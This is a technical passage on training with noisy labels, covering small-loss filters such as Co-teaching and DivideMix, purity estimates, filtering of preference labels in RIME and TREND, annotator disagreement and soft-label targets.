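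Nasser and Tiegel (2022) proved in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below the ceiling, even when the best separator has an error close to zero. Their result doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples in ways that averages can't reproduce, but few such algorithms are known. It also concerns the worst-case distribution of items. Menon and colleagues cite work showing that efficient learning is possible under Massart noise when the items have a convenient distribution, such as a uniform distribution over a sphere.

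## Filtering out bad labels with a known noise proportion

Loss correction keeps every label and adjusts training for the average effect of the errors. A filter instead tries to find the wrong labels and leave them out. If it removed them all, ordinary training would need no correction. Most filters for neural networks use small-loss selection, which keeps the examples that the model currently fits best and treats the rest as mislabelled. The flip rate sets the keep rate, the share of examples retained, so a team that believes 20% of its labels are wrong keeps 80%.

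The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network briefly on all the data.
2. Compute the loss of each example from its recorded label.
3. Rank the examples by loss and keep the lowest share, as set by the keep rate.
4. Train on those examples, then return to step 2.

An example that the filter drops in one round can return in a later one if its loss has fallen in the meantime.

The method relies on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones. Suppose a dataset with ten animal classes includes 1,000 photographs of cats, and annotators mislabelled 400 of them at random. The 600 correct labels all teach the network to link whiskers and pointed ears with "cat". The 400 wrong labels are spread across the other nine classes, about 44 in each, and the cats labelled "dog" have nothing in common that sets them apart from the other cats. The network can fit those labels only by memorising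 the photographs individually, which takes longer.

The effect appears in ordinary training. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing half the labels with random ones. About 45% of the labels were wrong, because a random label is sometimes right. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images peaked at 79% but averaged only 58% over the last ten of 300 epochs (passes through the data). Small-loss selection uses losses from early in training to choose which examples the network trains on later.

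The losses of correct and wrong labels separate more clearly when the errors are spread evenly across the other classes than when they all fall in one. Suppose the network has learned only what cats have in common, so that its probabilities for a cat match the frequencies of the recorded labels. With the 400 errors spread evenly, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and each other class 0.044, so a correct label has a loss of 0.51 and a wrong one a loss of 3.11. If annotators had instead labelled all 400 mislabelled cats as lynxes, the network would give "lynx" a probability of 0.4, and the wrong labels would have a loss of only 0.92. Correct labels would still have the lower loss, but the difference in loss between an easy photograph and a hard one can easily exceed that gap of 0.4.

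### Co-teaching

A network that filters its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it keeps an example with a wrong label, training on that example lowers its loss, which makes the network more likely to keep it in the next round. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) tries to prevent this by training two networks that start from different random weights. In each batch of 128 examples, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is small, and the other network trains on them. If network A has begun to memorise a wrong label, it passes that label to network B, but A's own update uses B's selection, which may well leave the label out.

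The keep rate starts high and falls over the first ten epochs:

keep rate in epoch T = 1 − ρ · min(T/10, 1).

At a flip rate of 45%, the networks keep 95.5% of each batch in the first epoch, 77.5% in the fifth and 55% from the tenth onwards. The early epochs can safely use almost every example because the networks haven't yet had time to memorise the wrong labels. Han and colleagues set ρ to the true flip rate, and suggested estimating the rate from validation data when it is unknown.

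They tested symmetric noise and pair flips, in which all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Loss correction | One network filtering for itself | Co-teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
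| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.3 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.9 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair flips | 49.5 | 6.6 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 47.6 | 61.9 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 25.2 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair flips | 32.0 | 1.6 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

Loss correction did best under light symmetric noise, where discarding labels helps less. Its accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing under pair flips on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues attribute this to a bad estimate of the transition matrix, which the method had to infer from a network trained on the noisy labels. Co-teaching was given the true flip rate, so the comparison isn't quite even. Co-teaching's second network helped most under pair flips on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy by 14 points. On CIFAR-100, Co-teaching beat ordinary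 training by less than three points under the same noise.

### Keeping too much or too little

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If every wrong label had a higher loss than every correct one, keeping the 800 labels with the lowest losses (a keep rate of 80%) would separate them exactly. Real losses overlap, so the right-hand half of the table is based on the assumption that the losses of correct and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart.

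| Keep rate | Perfect ranking: wrong labels kept | Perfect ranking: correct labels lost | Overlapping losses: wrong labels kept | Overlapping losses: correct labels lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 112 | 12 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| 60% | 0 | 200 | 17 | 217 |

When the keep rate matches the true share of correct labels, the filter keeps exactly as many labels as there are correct ones, so it loses one correct label for every wrong one it keeps. When the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap, 7% of the kept labels are still wrong at a keep rate of 80%. Cutting the rate to 60% brings this below 3% but discards more than a quarter of the correct labels.

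The lost labels are also a biased sample, because they belong to the examples the network fits worst, such as cats photographed from behind or pictures on which careful annotators would disagree. If the filter drops these examples in every round, the network may never learn the less common ways a cat can look.

Han and colleagues varied the assumed flip rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These are the test accuracies in per cent.

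| True noise | Half the true rate | Three quarters | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% symmetric | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| 50% symmetric | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| 45% pair flips | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |

In all three cases, assuming a flip rate 25% too high worked better than using the true rate. With loss correction, overestimating the flip rate is the more dangerous mistake, but with this filter a modest overestimate helped and an underestimate always hurt. Overlap between the losses of correct and wrong labels would explain this, because a stricter filter removes more of the wrong labels with low losses. MNIST also tolerates strict filtering because handwritten digits are so alike that a network can learn them from a fraction of the data. On a dataset with many rare cases, strict filtering would probably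 reduce accuracy sooner. Even on MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply under heavy noise once the filter discarded more than two thirds of the labels.

Applying the keep rate batch by batch adds a small error. At a flip rate of 20%, a batch of 128 contains about 26 wrong labels on average, but roughly a quarter of batches contain fewer than 21 or more than 30. A fixed keep rate therefore retains some wrong labels in one batch and discards correct ones in another, even if the ranking is perfect.

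### The purity of a filtered set

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, derived a formula for the purity of a filtered set, the share of kept labels that are correct. Their filter splits the data at random into two halves, trains a network on one half, and keeps the examples in the other half whose recorded label matches the network's prediction. The halves then swap roles. With two classes this is close to small-loss selection, which ranks examples by loss, because a prediction agrees with the recorded label exactly when the loss is below 0.69.

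The derivation starts from a claim about large networks trained until they converge, which is that they reproduce the noise on new examples. If annotators mislabelled 40% of the cats, the network misclassifies 40% of new cats, with the same distribution over the wrong classes. It behaves much as if it copied the label of the most similar training photograph. For a new cat, the prediction and the recorded label are then like two independent annotators with the same error rates. Under symmetric noise with K classes, both are correct with probability (1 − ρ)². They agree on any particular wrong class with probability (ρ/(K − 1))², and there are K − 1 wrong classes, so

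purity = (1 − ρ)² / [(1 − ρ)² + ρ²/(K − 1)].

If every flip from a class goes to the same other class, the last term becomes ρ², because two wrong labels for items of the same class always match. With 1,000 labels and a flip rate of 40%, the filter leaves the following.

| Noise | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten classes, symmetric | 360 | 18 | 95% |
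| Ten classes, pair flips | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| Two classes, symmetric | 360 | 160 | 69% |

In each case the filter discards 240 of the 600 correct labels. The last row applies to preference labels, which usually record one of two choices. Symmetric noise is easy to filter in a ten-class problem because the errors are spread over nine wrong classes and rarely coincide. With two classes, every error on an item produces the same wrong label, so symmetric noise is no easier to filter than pair flips. The gap between ten and two classes is smaller at lower flip rates. At a 20% flip rate, purity is 99% with ten classes and 94% with two, and at 30% it is 98% and 84%.

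These figures depend on three conditions. First, within each true class, the label errors must be independent of the network's errors. If some cats look like lynxes, annotators and the network may both mislabel them, so their errors will match more often and the purity will be lower. Second, the correct label must be the most common one within each true class, which for pair flips means a flip rate below one half. Otherwise the filter doesn't make the data cleaner. Third, the filter must use the network's predictions on examples it didn't train on, because the predictions of a network that had memorised its training labels would match all of them.

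Chen and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, chosen to demonstrate the worst case, and the measured purity was close to the predicted curve for both kinds of noise. A 32-layer network trained for 50 epochs memorised less and exceeded the formula's predictions for both purity and the share of correct labels kept. After four rounds at 50% symmetric noise, it had kept about 90% of the correct labels, and about 10% of the labels it kept were wrong. The 69% for preference labels is therefore the purity to expect from a filter that has memorised the noise. A network that had learned only the shared pattern would predict the likelier choice for every item, and with random flips and one correct answer per item, its purity would be 100% even with two classes.

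### Filters that do without the flip rate

Chen and colleagues also used the agreement rate to estimate the flip rate. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the network and the labels should agree on 37.8% of examples, so a team that observes this figure can infer a 40% flip rate. But the calculation requires knowing the pattern of the noise. Pair flips at 40% would produce 52% agreement, and the symmetric equation would then give an estimated flip rate of only 29%. Chen and colleagues used the symmetric equation in all their experiments, including those with pair flips.

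DivideMix infers the split from the distribution of the losses. After a few epochs of ordinary training, it fits two overlapping bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture, to the losses of all the examples, and treats the curve with the lower average as the examples with correct labels. It normally keeps a label if the example has at least a 50% probability of belonging to that curve. Otherwise it discards the label but keeps the photograph in training, with a new label guessed from the average prediction of two networks. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division of the data.

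The method doesn't need a keep rate, but it does need the losses to form two groups, with the wrong labels in the higher one. Li, Socher and Hoi found that the losses didn't separate this way under 40% asymmetric noise, in which they changed labels to similar classes, such as deer to horse. During the initial training the network quickly fitted the wrong labels too, so most losses fell close to zero and the mixture model couldn't separate the two groups. They added a penalty on confident predictions, which spread the losses out again. An earlier method that used a different family of curves had also failed under asymmetric noise.

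With the penalty in place, DivideMix reached a best accuracy of 93.4% on this noise, compared with 85.0% for ordinary training. Part of the gain came from a step after the filter that blends each kept label with the network's own prediction. Removing the blending lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points when Li, Socher and Hoi replaced 20% to 80% of the labels at random, but by 5.7 points under asymmetric noise. We would expect this difference from the purity formula, since more wrong labels survive the filter when errors favour one class.

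A two-curve mixture also splits any dataset into two groups, so on one with no wrong labels it would separate easy examples from hard ones. DivideMix did use some knowledge of the noise. Its threshold was raised to 60% at the highest noise level tested, and a small validation set was used to choose how much weight to give the unlabelled photographs. *SemiNLL* (2020) notes that DivideMix divides the data only once per epoch, so the effects of a wrong division build up until the next one. The *SemiNLL* variant divides each batch anew and updates the networks immediately afterwards.

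Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, set a separate threshold for each recorded class in each batch. They do this because networks fit some classes less closely than others even when the labels are correct, so a common threshold would discard too many examples from the harder classes. Among the examples labelled "cat" in a batch, their method keeps those whose predicted probability of "cat" is at least one standard deviation above the mean. If the probabilities followed a bell curve, it would keep about 16% of the examples at any flip rate. The rule is strict enough to tolerate a lot of noise without estimating it.

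This rule works only for some distributions of predicted probabilities. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for ten examples in a batch and 0.01 for three others. The mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the threshold is 1.18 and no example qualifies, even though the two groups are clearly separated. Patel and Sastry also assume class-conditional noise in which the correct label is the most common one for each true class.

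### Filtering preference labels

Filtering bad labels is harder in preference-based reinforcement learning. Datasets are often small, sometimes only a few hundred comparisons between clips. The agent's behaviour also changes during training, so a correct label can have a high loss because the reward model has not been trained on that kind of behaviour.

*RIME* builds on PEBBLE, a standard algorithm without a filter, and replaces the keep rate with a threshold on the divergence between the recorded choice and the model's prediction. When the teacher has picked one of the clips, this divergence is just the cross-entropy loss. The threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most L. The model then gives each correct choice a probability of at least e^(−L), and the reverse choice at most 1 − e^(−L), so a flipped label must have a loss of at least

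−ln(1 − e^(−L)) ≈ −ln L + L/2.

If L is 0.2, every flipped label has a loss of at least 1.71, and any threshold between the two values separates all the flipped labels from the correct ones. The gap closes when L reaches 0.69, the loss of a 50/50 prediction. The guarantee therefore holds only if the model already gives the right clip the higher probability in every correctly labelled pair. Models that need a filter seldom meet this condition.

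No one can observe L without knowing which labels are correct, so RIME substitutes the largest loss among the pairs that it used in the previous update, plus a margin for unfamiliar behaviour. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. RIME leaves out pairs whose loss is above this threshold, unless the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning that the model gives the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand. In that case, RIME reverses the label and trains on the pair. This recovers mislabelled pairs that other filters would discard, but it also turns a correct label into a wrong one when the model is confidently mistaken.

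A random reward model gives a filter no basis for judging labels, so RIME warm-starts the model before any labels arrive. The agent earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, and the reward model learns to predict that bonus. The next table shows how much each component added in tests with uniform flips. Walker is a simulated walking robot, scored by total reward, and Button-press is a robot-arm task, scored by success rate in per cent.

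| Version | Walker, 10% flips | Walker, 30% flips | Button-press, 10% flips | Button-press, 30% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEBBLE, no additions | 749 | 431 | 93.1 | 22.0 |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7 | 25.8 |
| Filter and reversal, no warm start | 688 | 457 | 97.2 | 64.7 |
| Warm start and filter, no reversal | 842 | 693 | 96.9 | 51.4 |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 99.9 | 80.0 |

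On Walker, with at most 1,000 labels, the filter did little or nothing without the warm start. On Button-press, with at least 10,000 labels, it accounted for most of the gain. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The main experiments covered six tasks and five flip rates up to 30%. Averaged over those rates, RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on five tasks and tied on the sixth. The runs at flip rates of 20% and above used at least twice as many labels, so they understate how much the noise hurts performance. With the number of labels held constant, raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% cut the Walker score from 909 to 493 and the Button-press success rate from 99.9% to 38.8%.

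*RIME* compares its method with a simpler filter on data with 30% of labels flipped. The filter discards high-loss pairs, gradually increasing the discarded share to 30%, the true flip rate. It came fairly close on some tasks.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button-press | Hammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
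| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2 | 17.8 |
| With a 30% drop rate | 572 | 295 | 74.1 | 37.6 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0 | 58.5 |

On Quadruped and Button-press, using the known flip rate to filter out bad labels helped almost as much as the full RIME method. Label smoothing, which blends the two possible choices as conservative DPO does, made little difference.

RIME was also tested in one small trial with people, in which five students with no robotics background gave 100 judgements on a simulated hopping robot that was supposed to learn backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. The students' mistakes were probably not random flips, so the trial doesn't count as a test of uniform noise at 40%.

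*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extends Co-teaching to three reward models and returns to a fixed keep rate. Each model picks small-loss pairs for the next, with the third picking for the first. The keep rate stays at 60%, which matches the true share of correct labels only when 40% are wrong. When 20% are flipped, of every 1,000 labels, it discards at least 200 correct ones. If the annotators' error rate drifted, the keep rate would be wrong for part of the training. In tests with 40% of labels flipped, keep rates between 50% and 65% mostly gave similar results.

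TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The agent first learns to imitate them, then continues to train on them alongside its own experience. Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three robot-arm tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped uniformly. At 40%, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks, and it beat PEBBLE and RIME when those methods had the same demonstrations.

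Much of this came from the demonstrations. On Button-press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. The three-model filter alone raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the filter prevented complete failure but didn't lead to strong performance.

On the Hammer task with 40% flips, about 80% of the labels that passed TREND's filter were correct, compared with the 69% predicted for a filter that has memorised the noise. Out of 1,000 labels, TREND would keep 600, of which about 120 are wrong, and discard about 120 correct ones. Random flips at rate ρ multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so the original 1,000 labels are worth about 40 clean ones. The 600 kept labels would be worth about 216 if their errors were random, but the errors that pass the filter are the ones that fit the reward models' current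 predictions. A loss correction that assumed symmetric 20% noise would therefore not remove them.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024 that compared images of the two clips. On a drawer-opening task, it chose the wrong clip 36.4% of the time. TREND still succeeded in about 90% of attempts, compared with about 40% for an unfiltered method given one demonstration. On the other two tasks, the error rate was as high as 50%, and both methods struggled.

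## When the correct label is itself uncertain

A filter treats labels that don't fit the pattern as mistakes, which makes sense only if the ground truth is deterministic, meaning that each item has one correct label and any disagreement between annotators involves a mistake. With enough votes, the most frequent label is then almost certain to be right if annotators err independently and the item's flip rate is below one half. This holds even if the errors favour one class, cluster on hard items or become more common late in a shift. Suppose annotators sorting photographs into cats and dogs mislabel a sharp photograph 5% of the time and a blurred one 45% of the time. A majority vote among five of them is right 99.9% of the time for the sharp photograph and 59% of the time for the blurred one, and the second figure would also approach 100% with more votes.

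The premise can fail because the item lacks information. A photograph may be too dark for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a lynx, even though the animal was one or the other. The premise can also fail because no single answer exists, as when one reader prefers a short reply and another prefers a detailed one. In both cases the clean posterior p lies between 0 and 1, and careful annotators will disagree. The majority label is then less reliable too, because unequal flip rates can change which label is most common.

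### Filtering a divided preference

Suppose careful annotators choose response A over response B 60% of the time, and slips then reverse 20% of all choices. Out of 100 recorded choices, the average result is:

| Annotator's real preference | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (60 annotators) | 48 | 12 |
| B (40 annotators) | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 56 | 44 |

Of the 44 B labels, 32 (73%) are honest opinions and 12 are slips. A filter that removed all 44 would discard the honest opinions along with the slips, and it would keep the other eight slips because they agree with the majority. The remaining labels would show a unanimous preference for A.

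Small-loss selection with a keep rate of 80% causes a smaller error in the same direction. A model that has learned the recorded frequencies gives each A label a loss of 0.58 and each B label a loss of 0.82. The filter therefore drops 20 B labels and leaves 56 A labels and 24 B labels, which raises the estimated preference for A to 70%. If the dataset also contained clear pairs, the filter would first remove the wrong labels on those pairs, because such labels have higher losses, and then remove honest minority choices until it had filled its quota.

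These changes affect the learned rewards, because ordinary DPO reproduces the odds in its training data. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who choose the more popular one.

| Training data | Share choosing A | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful annotators | 60% | 0.41 |
| Recorded labels | 56% | 0.24 |
| Recorded labels, corrected for 20% flips | 60% | 0.41 |
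| Filtered at an 80% keep rate | 70% | 0.85 |
| All B labels removed | 100% | No finite value |

Random flips make the preference look weaker than it is, while filtering makes it look stronger. If filtering removes every B label, a wider gap between A and B always fits the remaining data better, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

In DPO, a response's implicit reward is a constant, often 0.1, times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. With a constant of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58, and a gap of 0.85 multiplies them by about 4,800. The model trained on filtered labels would almost never give the response that 40% of careful annotators preferred.

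Loss correction works for divided preferences if the flip rate is right. But a team that assumes each pair has one correct answer would attribute all the B labels, 44% of the total, to error. Correcting for a 44% flip rate then gives an estimated preference for A of (0.56 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.88), or 100%, which is the same false certainty that the filter produces.

### What repeated labels can separate

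With one label per item, a team can't tell whether careful annotators would disagree about an item or the item has a clear answer but noisy labels. A recorded label is equally likely to be A or B if half of all careful annotators would choose A, or if everyone prefers A but annotators answer at random. Pooling similar items shows the overall share of A labels but not its cause. Li and colleagues built one of their noise models around this problem by concentrating errors on pairs of clips that are hard to judge and have similar predicted rewards, which makes it difficult for a reward model to distinguish ambiguity from annotation error.

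Repeated labels help, but it matters who gives them. The table below compares three explanations for a 56% share of A labels, assuming each annotator has a stable opinion and any slips are independent of one another.

| Explanation | Prefer A | Flip rate | Two annotators agree | One annotator gives the same answer twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One right answer, many slips | 100% | 44% | 51% | 51% |
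| Divided opinion, some slips | 60% | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Divided opinion, no slips | 56% | 0% | 51% | 100% |

Labels from more annotators show that the item is contested, but annotators agree at the same rate in every row. Methods that estimate the flip rate from this agreement assume a single true label, so they would select the first row. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method.

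Asking the same annotator to label an item again can separate firm opinions from slips, but it measures consistency rather than correctness. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way both times appears to hold a firm opinion, and someone who changes their mind appears to have slipped. Annotators who remember their first answer will also seem more consistent than they are.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, in which people compared pairs of responses and judged some of the pairs again in a later session. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These two groups contained only about 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. The 68% matches the middle row of the table, but it doesn't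 establish a 20% flip rate, because participants could also answer "about the same".

### Measured disagreement in images and text

Photographs of everyday objects come close to having one correct label each. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, for a dataset called CIFAR-10H, and excluded people who failed attention checks. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gave each of these images an uncertainty score, and more than 80% scored below 0.1, so the original label describes most of them well. Peterson and colleagues chose small images partly because low resolution makes people disagree more. They expected sharp photographs of distinct objects to produce too little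 disagreement to be useful.

Judgements about language vary more. In natural language inference, annotators read a passage and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal's *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. The items from two of these datasets, SNLI and MNLI, were only those on which just three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of these SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The items whose majority label changed make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

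Nie and colleagues relabelled every development item in the third dataset, in which annotators choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story turned out. The new majority label differed from the single original label on 10.6% of items.

Two SNLI items show how little can be learned from five labels. One passage describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The other describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Both items originally had three votes for "correct" and two for "neither". With 100 new labels each, the parachute item split 50–50, while the headphones item went 93 to 7 in favour of "neither".

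Carelessness is unlikely to explain an even split. Nie and colleagues screened annotators with items that nearly everyone answers the same way, and accuracy on these settled at around 92%. Slips at that rate would split the answers to a clear item roughly 92–8, although people may well slip more often on harder items. A separate group of 100 annotators labelled a sample of the items and produced nearly the same distributions, so the splits are unlikely to be accidents of sampling. The splits could still contain errors, because a misleading sentence would mislead both groups equally often.

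### Separating mistakes from valid disagreement

Annotators sometimes give the same item different labels for valid reasons, which researchers call human label variation. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate this variation from error by asking annotators to review their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, with more than one label allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

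The first round produced 878 distinct labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors by this test. The other 749 average 1.5 valid labels per item. A stricter test, which required approval from at least two of the other three annotators, left 1.28 per item. Errors and valid disagreement were therefore both common, at least on items selected for low agreement. Some of the errors may be changes of mind, since the annotators saw one another's explanations while judging their own.

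Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Three of the methods tracked the probability a small network gave each label during training, much as a small-loss filter does. Of the 100 labels each of these methods ranked as most suspicious, only 18 to 24 were errors on average, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. When labels were ranked by how many of the four annotators had chosen them, fewest first, the top 100 included 42 errors. GPT-4 found 46, but its input included the explanations, which the networks did not receive.

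The networks were trained on only 500 items, so a larger dataset might produce better results. Even so, the test suggests that a filter's success on random flips doesn't show that it can separate mistakes from minority opinions. The network's probabilities were more useful when combined with repeated labels. The most accurate overall ranking sorted labels by the number of annotators who had given them and broke ties with the network's average probability.

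Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to investigate where disagreement comes from. Their framework has four sources:

- Some items are hard for everyone. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk.
- Some annotators are consistently less accurate or stricter than others.
- The same annotator may be tired or distracted on one occasion and not on another.
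- Annotators may hold different but stable views of what the correct label is.

Chew and colleagues estimated how much the likelihood of one annotator accepting another's label varied with each factor. The variance was 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the particular pairing of two annotators and 0.02 for the person who gave the label. They conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth.

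The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The item mattered nearly as much as the judge, and some judges may have been stricter than others. The pairings, the clearest sign of shared interpretations, mattered much less. Estimates of the differences between people are also rough because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues caution that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or received the same training, not because they share an interpretation.

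### Disagreement in preference data

Annotators often disagree when they compare language-model responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. If every pair had one right answer and ties were impossible, independent experts who disagreed this often would be doing no better than guessing. But the scale includes a tie, so in some of these disagreements the experts did not prefer opposite responses.

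Despite this, the experts and the crowdworkers ranked the six models in exactly the same order, which would happen once in 720 times if the rankings were random. Averaging over thousands of pairs can give a reliable ranking even when individual labels are unreliable. But the rankings matched partly because there were so few models. *Whose Gold?* estimates that the same differences between annotators would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard with probability 0.86.

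Agreement is much higher when the task comes with fixed criteria. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged 2,400 answers to legal questions on points such as correctness and faithfulness to the sources, and a fixed procedure turned the judgements into preferences. Changing the judge left the preferred answer the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%. However, language models may make the same mistakes, so the labels they agree on may still be wrong.

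### One label or a distribution

A single target label works well when careful annotators would nearly all agree, as in identifying objects in clear photographs, reading handwritten digits and checking arithmetic. It also works well when the instructions settle the doubtful cases, as in grading legal answers against fixed criteria. For both kinds of task, Chew and colleagues recommend putting effort into clearer items and better instructions. Peterson and colleagues call the single label a useful simplification in many cases, although they show that it is the ideal training target only if every other label has zero probability.

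*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a practical reason to define the target clearly in preference training. In early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting, and specifying which preference each pair was meant to express helped to avoid this. The specification adds information to the item, so people who split 60–40 over which of two replies is better may agree almost unanimously on which is better for a reader who wants a short answer. The paper also reports that some preferences remain ill-defined or differ between people even with structured guidelines.

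When careful people who understand the task still disagree, a distribution over labels is the better target. They may disagree about whether a remark is offensive, what a sentence implies or which of two open-ended replies is better. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that attributes such disagreement to ambiguity, interpretation and differing values rather than noise. It cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about language models' behaviour are subjective and depend on context.

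Training towards a distribution usually means using soft labels, which give each possible answer a probability instead of naming one answer. Peterson and colleagues tested this by taking networks trained on CIFAR-10 and training them further on different versions of the labels. The table shows the cross-entropy of one network, PyramidNet, against the human distributions and against the original single labels, where lower is better.

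| Labels used for further training | Against human distributions | Against original labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original single labels | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| One average distribution per class | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| A separate distribution for each image | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Single labels sampled from each image's distribution | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Label distributions for individual images predicted human uncertainty better than class averages, which can't distinguish a clear image of a cat from an ambiguous one. The original labels were still slightly better for predicting the original labels. Single labels drawn at random from each image's distribution did as well as soft labels, so a dataset doesn't need to store probabilities as long as it keeps the minority answers.

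Soft labels also improved performance on unfamiliar images. In a separate experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network from scratch on either soft or single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set that included related but different objects, such as zebras in place of horses. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong.

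Preference datasets rarely have 50 judgements per item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes soft labels from the few votes available, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. With four votes, these labels are rough, because if annotators record A 56% of the time and never declare a tie, about 14% of such pairs will be unanimous by chance. Even with unlimited votes, the soft label in the earlier example would settle at 56%, not 60%, so it would still need a correction for the flip rate.

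Label distributions also matter for evaluation. Nie and colleagues found that 2020 language models matched the majority label about 90% of the time on the items with the most human agreement, but only about half the time on those with the least. When people are split almost evenly, a model that picks the label with one vote fewer has hardly made a mistake. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with the full distribution of human labels would show whether they reflect that disagreement.

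Anyone who uses a label distribution must also decide whose answers it should represent. *Hidden Consensus* notes that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, but a soft label also depends on who was in the annotator pool. A soft label of 60% for A could mean that everyone slightly favours A, or that 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. In the second case, a model given each user's group could satisfy everyone, but only if its training data recorded who gave each label.

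## When one kind of mistake is more common than the other

The guarantees for symmetric noise require annotators to make both kinds of mistake equally often, and in many tasks they don't. If each kind of mistake has its own fixed rate, the general formula for the noisy posterior simplifies to

q = (1 − ρ₁)p + ρ₀(1 − p) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)p.

The factor in front of p is the Youden index, J. As long as J is positive, q still rises in a straight line as p rises. But an item with p = 0.5 now has

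q = (1 + ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2,

which equals one half only if the two rates are equal.

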